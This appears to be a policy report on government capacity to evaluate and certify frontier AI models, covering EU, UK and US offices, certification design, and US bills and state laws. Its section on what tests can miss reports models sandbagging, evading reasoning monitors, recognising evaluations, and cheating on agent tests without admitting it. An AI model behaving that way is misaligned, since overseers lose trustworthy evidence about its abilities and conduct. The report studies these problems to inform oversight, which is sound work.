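Those figures leave out the work of designing the test and judging the result. Someone had to build a well-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. The test also had limits: AISI had the models' safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. An expert had to notice the mistake and decide how much it changed the result. AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own rating of the two models as "Critical" for cyber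 risk, which required judgment as well as a count of successful runs.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In April 2026 a model beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models were beating its hardest one every time. Once every new model can beat a test network, the results no longer show which model is more dangerous, so AISI needs to build a harder one. An office that spent its whole budget on a good set of tests in 2026 could find much of the set useless in 2027.

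Judging the results takes longer for agents, models that carry out many steps without a person directing them. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and an evaluator will notice the mistake only by checking every step. CAISI's own research has found that agents also try to cheat on tests, so a high score may need checking too.

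Secure facilities are expensive because an office has to pay for them before it tests anything, and they cost about the same whether it evaluates two models a year or twenty. CAISI can use other agencies' classified sites, while the Commission is building its own. Getting access to a model takes little money or staff time when the developer cooperates. When the developer refuses, the AI Office can pursue access through formal decisions and possibly court cases, which take staff time, but CAISI cannot get access however much it spends.

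### How many models the offices could evaluate

Neither office publishes how much staff time an evaluation takes, so any estimate of capacity requires assumptions. In August the Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. If each company releases three major models a year, there would be about 30 to evaluate annually.

The Commission has singled out four main dangers: chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Suppose that two people spend five weeks on each. A full evaluation then takes 40 staff-weeks. Suppose also that a staff member works 44 weeks a year and spends half of that time evaluating models. The other half goes on designing tests, reading companies' documents and following up incidents. Each person then provides 22 staff-weeks a year:

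*evaluations per year = technical staff × 22 ÷ 40*

The AI Office could carry out about 21 full evaluations a year with 38 people, CAISI about 16 with 30, and AISI about 55 with 100. CAISI actually completed more than 40 evaluations in roughly two years, or about 20 a year, though some may have been much narrower than a full evaluation.

The next table shows what share of major releases each office could cover if developers released models faster.

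| Major releases per year | CAISI | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (three per company) | 55% | 70% | All |
| 60 (six per company) | 28% | 35% | 92% |
| 120 (one a month per company) | 14% | 17% | 46% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an evaluation takes 40 staff-weeks. If it took 20, the AI Office could cover all 30 releases, and if it took 80, about a third of them. Most but not all of the unit's 38 staff have technical backgrounds, so counting them all as evaluators slightly overstates the Office's capacity.

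Releases also tend to come close together, which an annual average does not show. Under these assumptions, the AI Office has 19 people evaluating at any time, enough for two teams of eight. If three companies launched models in the same week, one model would wait five weeks. CAISI could put a full team on only one of the three. The wait would delay a launch only if the law required a certificate first, and the AI Act does not require one.

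An office can save staff time by giving modest updates a shorter check. Many new models are modest updates of earlier ones, and rerunning existing tests on them might take 10 staff-weeks instead of 40. If the AI Office fully evaluated one model per company each year and gave the other 20 releases the shorter check, it would need 600 staff-weeks. It has 836, and even CAISI has 660. With 60 releases, the same plan would need 900 staff-weeks, slightly more than the AI Office has, and with 120 it would need 1,500. A developer might describe a major change as an update, or a small change might make a model much more dangerous, so the office would need enough information about each release to notice.

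Concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, as Touzet of SaferAI recommended, would also reduce the workload. The Office is already busy with other work on these companies. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, and staff have to read the answers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

New staff would help, but the pace of releases could outgrow the added capacity. Twenty more people in the safety unit would raise its capacity to about 32 full evaluations a year, just enough for the present pace. Christoph reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models in the EU by 2030. Many of them would be lawyers and policy officials, but even if all were evaluators, they could handle only 88 full evaluations a year, enough for six releases per company but not twelve.

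### Contractors and AI tools

The AI Office can use outside contractors for some of its testing. It put €9.08 million out to tender for technical help with assessing risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts deal with particular risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at €1.8 million and the one on cyberattacks at €2 million.

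A group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the weapons contract. FAR.AI Staff (2026) write in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that over three years the group will develop risk scenarios and thresholds, build tests and assess frontier models. If all six contracts last three years and a contractor costs €150,000 a year, the tender pays for about 20 people. If they spent half their time on evaluations, they could do 11 more a year, bringing the AI Office's total to about 32. That is again enough to cover 30 releases but far short of 60.

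In July 2025 AISI also hired an outside partner to evaluate models' cyber abilities and autonomy. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records 18 bids, so there is evidently some competition for such work. Narrow fields may still have few specialists, since SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's group, also builds biological tests for CAISI. Sharing a contractor saves money, but if SecureBio overlooked a danger, both governments could miss it.

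AI tools can reduce the staff time needed for each test. CAISI has built an imitation office network to test whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, and used language models to generate thousands of realistic files for it. It has also automated the search for attacks with a system that tries many, keeps the ones that work best and varies them. Both jobs would have taken people far longer by hand.

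If AI tools halved the staff time per evaluation, the same staff could evaluate twice as many releases. Halving may be optimistic, because the tools save more time on running tests than on interpreting the results. AI companies also use AI to speed up their own work, so regulators may have more models to test.

Relying on outside help may leave the regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office already works partly with the companies' own criteria and know-how, including their ideas of what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Hiring more contractors would not reduce this dependence if they learned their methods from the same companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the Act's most demanding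 duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as how much computing power a company used and how its evaluations turned out.

The risk is greatest when the company under test chooses or pays the evaluator. FAR.AI's group is in a better position because the Commission pays it and can demand access on its behalf. AI tools bring a similar risk if they run on a model made by the company under test, since the model might score its maker's products too high. An office can reduce this risk by using models from several companies and having its own staff check a sample of the results by hand. Checking a sample takes far fewer people than running every test, but they must be skilled enough to catch mistakes made by contractors or tools.

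The Commission is considering "embedded" evaluation, in which independent experts get almost the same access as a company's employees for an extended period. The AI Office will hold a workshop on it in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these experts, what they may publish, and whether cooling-off periods and rotation would keep them independent. Hungary has gone further and proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside the companies. Placing two people at each of the ten leading developers would take 20 staff, more than the estimated 19 the AI Office could spare for evaluations.

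## What a certification scheme for frontier models would require

The AI Office could not certify a major model even if it had enough staff to evaluate them all, because the AI Act does not create a certificate for it to issue. Certification would also need a written standard, an assessor whose competence someone has checked, a pass mark, and rules for what happens when the model changes.

If the law forbade selling a frontier model without a certificate, someone would have to define what the certificate covers, test the model, decide whether it passes, and keep checking it for as long as it is on sale. Europe already has parts of this process, but they belong to separate schemes.

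### The nearest existing schemes

The closest legal precedent is the AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act lists requirements, technical standards make them specific enough for an engineer to check, and the provider or a notified body confirms that the system meets them. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a system following the official European standards meets the requirements those standards cover.

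This scheme is not yet running. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments. The package took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started. Help Net Security gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In a text of the amendments, the Council of the European Union blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies and procedures for conformity assessment. Standards for frontier models ought to be harder to write than those for recruitment software, because frontier models have a much wider range of uses.

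A developer can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) distinguishes this kind of check from a product assessment and recommends that companies obtain a certificate for each. Alder 2's developer could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if Alder 2 gave real help to someone building a weapon, because the certificate would show that the company had procedures for managing such risks, but not that they had worked for this model.

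For frontier models themselves, the nearest arrangement is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. In addition to their own tests, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code allows two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
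2. The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A new frontier model normally outscores its predecessors, so the first exception should rarely apply. The second could help a small developer, but OpenAI would struggle to use it after naming four outside evaluators in November.

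The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, only some of which make models with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission and the AI Board accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, so a signatory that follows it gets less paperwork and more legal certainty. Article 55 requires a company that has not signed, such as Meta, to have its model evaluated, but does not expressly require an outside evaluator.

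Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. The Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on sale, and can accept it up to 15 business days late. The developer, not the Office, decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### What the certificate covers

The name "Alder 2" would probably refer to several products. The developer might sell a full version and a cheaper one, give trusted partners a version with fewer safeguards, and let its own engineers use one with access to internal systems. An assessor could test the safest version and miss a more dangerous one.

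*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each finding apply only to a specific model version, use and setting. It argues that the need for an outside assessor depends on how people use a model. The same model can screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs independent verification.

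Brundage and colleagues would instead audit the company as a whole, partly because anyone who steals the weights can run them without safeguards. The two proposals suit different harms. Whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends heavily on the employer's system, which the high-risk rules are meant to cover, but its ability to plan a cyberattack depends much less on the product it is used in. A certificate aimed at catastrophic harm would therefore have to cover every version of Alder 2 that anyone can use and the security of the company that holds the weights.

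The law would also have to settle which models need a certificate. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, far more than either government office could evaluate.

### The standard

According to Brundage and colleagues, there are no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also found little consensus on how to run outside assessments, what they should cover, or how to disclose and act on the results.

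The Code requires evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", rigorous and reproducible. This standard works as a general duty because it rises as methods improve. But a certifier needs a more exact standard, because two competent assessors could disagree about what the state of the art is and reach opposite verdicts on Alder 2.

Some narrower standards exist, such as AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. It governs how evaluators work but doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be.

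Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with the criteria that assessors can already check and adding the others as reliable tests are developed. For Alder 2, a first standard might cover whether the developer had protected the weights and run the tests it promised. A requirement that the model not deceive its users would have to wait until there was a reliable test for it.

### The assessor and who pays

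ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. No equivalent standard exists for assessors of frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that there are no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators.

One proposal borrows a method from forensic science, in which an examiner tests laboratories on samples whose correct results are already known. An accreditation body could similarly test would-be AI assessors by giving them a model with a planted flaw. Researchers have already run a similar exercise, in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

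Someone must also check assessors' work after they are accredited. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could revoke the accreditation of an assessor that did poor work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, in the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE's assess the models instead, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

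In most outside audits of algorithms today, the audited company pays the auditor, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). If Alder 2's developer chose its own assessor, it might not hire a strict one again for Alder 3. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

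Even when the fee is fixed in advance, an assessor may be lenient in the hope of getting the next job. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier models could stay below those limits with so few possible clients.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers be required to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the assessor. American drug companies already pay fees that finance government review of their medicines. Under the White House accord, however, each company hires its own auditor, and a compulsory fund would need legislation. Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture on an evaluation practice. A large consultancy could supply many staff quickly, but Kalkar and colleagues would forbid assessors to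 sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and advice is a large part of what consultancies sell.

### The evidence

The more deception a certificate has to rule out, the more evidence it needs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could state with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost estimates are very rough.

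| Level | Length | Access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months | Some access to model internals; safety records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
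| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditing 30 major releases a year at AAL-1 would cost $9 million to $18 million. That is roughly CAISI's entire budget or more, but the developers could easily afford it.

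Time is the bigger obstacle. If a company releases a major model every four months and an AAL-2 audit takes three months, requiring the audit before release would delay each model until a month before its successor was ready. The assessor could shorten the delay by auditing the company's security and procedures continuously and testing only the new model before its release.

The Code gives outside evaluators fairly strong terms on paper. They should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, access to the model's internals where appropriate, and enough computing power and time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

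Actual access can fall well short of that. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigation of one incident can be narrower than a certification test, but an assessor could hardly certify Alder 2 without being able to query it.

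*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A certification law would have to give assessors a right to access and specify how much access they get.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access and computing an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. Queries and computing mattered more than access in audits of whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four language models, but seeing more of the model was not crucial.

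The first two tasks used small classifiers, and the language models were far behind today's frontier, so the exact amounts won't apply to frontier models. But the results suggest that a standard could set the level of access according to what the assessor is checking. A developer might reasonably withhold some internals from an assessor checking for bias, but not from one checking whether the developer had tampered with the evidence.

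### What tests can miss

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions. Models often do better with more computing, better tools or extra training on the task, so a poor result may reflect too little effort by the tester. Signatories to the Code are expected to match what realistic attackers could get out of the model. That is hard to guarantee when an assessor has four weeks and a criminal group can keep working on the model for a year.

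Rare failures are also hard to find. Suppose that Alder 2 does nothing harmful in 3,000 test runs. At the 95 percent confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. If it were used a million times a day, it could then produce about 1,000 harmful results daily. An assessor would need about three million clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below about one in a million.

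That calculation depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is becoming less safe to assume. In its system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the card in November 2026, also reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Running the same test more times would not solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, starting at AAL-2.

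Models can also get a high score by cheating. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search CAISI's old test records. They found that some models had looked up answers online and others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw the test was about. On one internal hacking benchmark, cheating produced a successful solution in at least 4.8 percent of the records, compared with 0.3 percent or less for each kind of cheating on two public benchmarks. In July 2026 the UK's AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

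A model that cheats on a test of dangerous abilities looks more capable than it is, so a certifier might wrongly refuse it. Sandbagging, in which a model holds back and looks less capable, might lead a certifier to approve a dangerous model. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of each test, closing loopholes and standardising which tools a model may use. Certification would depend on assessors allowing the same tools, because otherwise Alder 2 might pass with an assessor that blocked internet access and fail with one that allowed it.

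### The pass mark

Suppose the standard let a model complete no more than 10 percent of a certain kind of hacking task, and Alder 2 completed 6 out of 100. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of that kind, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 percent, so the true rate could still be above the limit. To be confident that it was below 10 percent, the assessor could allow at most four successes.

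Choosing 10 percent is a political judgment about how much risk to accept, which statistics can't justify, and no government has published such a judgment for frontier models. Under the Code, each signatory defines its own risk levels, adds a safety margin and explains its choices to the AI Office. Alder 2's developer would therefore set its own pass mark. The NSA's classified threshold is for identifying models for voluntary review, not for failing them.

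A capability threshold alone would also be an awkward test for certification. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk and sells it with safeguards, so a certifier would have to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough for that level of risk. The threshold would need regular revision too, because refusing to certify Alder 2 would achieve little if people could already download an equally capable model.

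A certifier also needs a third result besides pass and fail. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company cannot get a better result by withholding information. If the law treated that finding as a refusal to certify, developers would have a strong reason to give the certifier access to their models.

### After the certificate

Kalkar and colleagues propose a short public statement for each evaluation, giving its result, its limits and the conditions under which it applies. The company and the body overseeing the assessors would get the full report. Alder 2's customers would learn more from the public statement than from a badge on a website, and attackers would not get details of the model's weaknesses.

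The Code already requires some monitoring after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They normally cannot block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's role. No independent body routinely checks whether the model on sale is still the one that evaluators tested.

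A signatory must complete a new risk assessment before it releases a deliberate change that undermines its earlier safety case. This applies even if the model's weights stay the same, because giving Alder 2 new tools or more computing power per answer could make it more dangerous. Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

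A certifier would have to decide which updates need a new test, and Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on this. Developers might put off security fixes if every small update had to wait for a test. If only major releases needed one, a company could avoid testing a large change by splitting it into small updates.

One proposal is a "live" certificate that would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the change. By contrast, Article 44 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets notified bodies issue certificates for high-risk systems that last up to four or five years, during which a frontier developer might replace its model a dozen times.

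Article 44 also lets a notified body suspend or withdraw a certificate if a system no longer meets the requirements. For frontier models, the Code commits signatories to restrict or withdraw a model if its risk becomes unacceptable, and the Commission can order them to do so. A certification law would have to add grounds for withdrawing the certificate, a way to appeal, and a plan to protect customers from suddenly losing access to a model, as happened with Fable. A certifier could often do less damage by suspending one dangerous feature or returning customers to the previous certified version.

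### Certifying the process instead

An assessor could certify that a developer ran the required tests, gave outsiders proper access, disclosed the results and followed its own release rules, without declaring the model safe. Brundage and colleagues give a similar example of an AAL-2 conclusion, in which auditors reproduce a company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Such a certificate would be useful even while the science of evaluation is weak, because it would expose companies that skipped tests or hid bad results.

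The main danger is that people would read a certificate as a promise of safety. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A company could also satisfy every procedural requirement and still release a dangerous model, as a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already can.

Regulators could still enforce a process certificate without agreement on how much hacking ability is too much. They could refuse one to a developer that gave its assessor five days instead of 20, or withheld the version of its model without safeguards.

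## US bills and state laws that would make evaluation mandatory

No federal law requires a developer to have a frontier model evaluated, but one bill in Congress would bring the US close to certifying a developer's process. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors, and would fine developers that withhold evidence. In early December 2026 the bill was still in committee, and its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it. Some states have already passed laws. California's and New York's make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois's requires annual outside audits.

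### Bills that keep testing voluntary

Two bills would write CAISI into law without letting it compel evaluations. The House version is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Testing would stay voluntary under both the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and the replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). CAISI could sign agreements with developers for classified or unclassified evaluations but would get no power to regulate or enforce.

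The bill would also bar federal, state and local authorities from regulating a developer's related activities on the basis of information the developer gave CAISI. Developers might share more as a result. But if a developer gave CAISI files showing that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, officials would need other evidence to restrict the model. The bill does not make clear whether this rule also covers what CAISI discovers in its own tests.

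The bill would allow CAISI to publish its evaluations but would not require it, so the White House could still press CAISI to keep them private.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for CAISI, twice what Congress now provides. Some lawmakers wanted much more, but according to Transformer, amendments to raise the figure were blocked by a rule that stops House bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, so CAISI could gain a legal basis and remain at $10 million a year.

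The Commerce Secretary could also study whether to move CAISI from NIST to another part of the department or make it its own agency, and whether it needs more powers. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or Defense, because Commerce's main job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The study is optional, so a Secretary who wanted to keep CAISI where it is could skip it.

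Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the second bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. CAISI would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies volunteered. NIST and the Energy Department would build facilities to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, using classified laboratories if necessary. But only CAISI and the company could see material that the company marked confidential, and other agencies would get aggregated information with identifying details removed. Read literally, this could stop CAISI from showing a developer's confidential files to the weapons experts it needs for classified tests.

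### A duty to hire an auditor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors, called independent verification organisations. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The largest developers would have needed a licensed auditor, but Transformer points out that they would not have had to follow the auditor's advice.

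According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the 269-page draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if introduced as one bill. Its authors therefore split it up. The rules for frontier developers became H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. It gives responsibility for licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI.

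A company's duties under the bill depend on its size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the time of release. It must also tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.
- A *large* developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Each year it must hire an independent auditor to check that it did.
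- A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

If a company's framework let it release a model capable of planning major cyberattacks, the annual auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework, while the verification organisation could report that the framework was inadequate.

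The bill gives the verification organisation a difficult standard to apply. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An auditor might have to weigh faster medical research against a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills thousands. Each licence applicant would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements.

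The verification organisation would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the organisation would have seven days after that to say whether the response was adequate. This procedure would not oblige the company to carry out the recommendations. However, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which could close part of that gap.

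A company would risk more by refusing access than by ignoring advice. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A single violation lasting a year could therefore bring a penalty of up to $365 million, which is less than one-thousandth of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. But the penalty would keep growing while the company refused, whereas the EU's fine for refusing access may be a single payment.

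Under the bill, a report is due every six months, but a developer does not have to wait for one before releasing a model. A company could therefore launch a model and replace it before the next report. The bill also does not expressly require a hands-on test of every model. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change or an incident.

Under the bill, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and could extend the suspension by 90 days at a time after a written finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Disobeying a suspension order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

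This would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer do so by private letter, a method Anthropic's critics and supporters debated in June. But Commerce justified its June letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, so it could argue that it could still use export controls for that reason.

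Auditors would also get broad legal protection. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verification organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But protection this broad would leave auditors with little to fear from the courts if they were careless, so the threat of losing their licences would have to deter carelessness.

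### Bills that would require testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, goes further by putting the government in charge of the tests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day, the same amount that the FRONTIER Act sets as a maximum.

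The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the programme as a way to "generate data-driven options for managing emerging risks". The bill makes taking part a condition of release but sets no pass mark, so it would not create a certificate of safety. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, already has classified facilities that would help with tests CAISI cannot lead. But ninety days is very little time to hire evaluators. If the programme could handle only about 16 full evaluations a year, the earlier estimate for CAISI, almost half of 30 major releases would have to wait or go out with a shorter check.

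H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would also mandate evaluation before deployment, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The bill addresses discrimination, so whether it applies depends on the kind of decision an algorithm helps make, such as who gets a job or a loan. A developer or a business using the algorithm would first check for plausible harm and, if it found any, would need an independent auditor to do a full evaluation. The FTC, state authorities and people who were harmed could enforce the law. The bill might require a bias evaluation for a frontier model that screened job applicants, but it would not require testing the model's hacking ability.

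| Federal bill | What a developer would have to do | Who evaluates | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Security and Innovation Act** | Nothing; agreements stay voluntary | CAISI | None | Out of House committee |
| **Future of AI Innovation Act** | Nothing; CAISI uses public or volunteered information | CAISI and other federal laboratories | None | Introduced in the Senate |
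| **FRONTIER Act** | Publish, report and, if large enough, hire auditors | Private auditors, with a government licence for the top tier | Up to $1 million per violation per day | In House committee; under revision |
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act** | Submit models above 10^26 operations for testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate |
| **AI Civil Rights Act** | Evaluate algorithms used in important decisions | The company, then an independent auditor | Government and private lawsuits | Introduced in the House |

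Two other proposals would let the government stop AI systems without creating a testing scheme. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as Reason reported that November. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, so developers could not gain permission by passing a test.

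### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, send the state a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to articleblogwebsite.web.app's *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. Developers must also explain their approach to outside assessment, but they do not have to commission an assessment.

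New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York does not require an outside evaluation.

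Illinois requires annual independent audits of frontier models under SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first such state requirement. The large developers all do business in several states, so an audit for Illinois would probably examine the same frameworks that they publish for California.

HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, could have added Utah to these states. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state senate.

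### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law (pre-emption), but has so far declined to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

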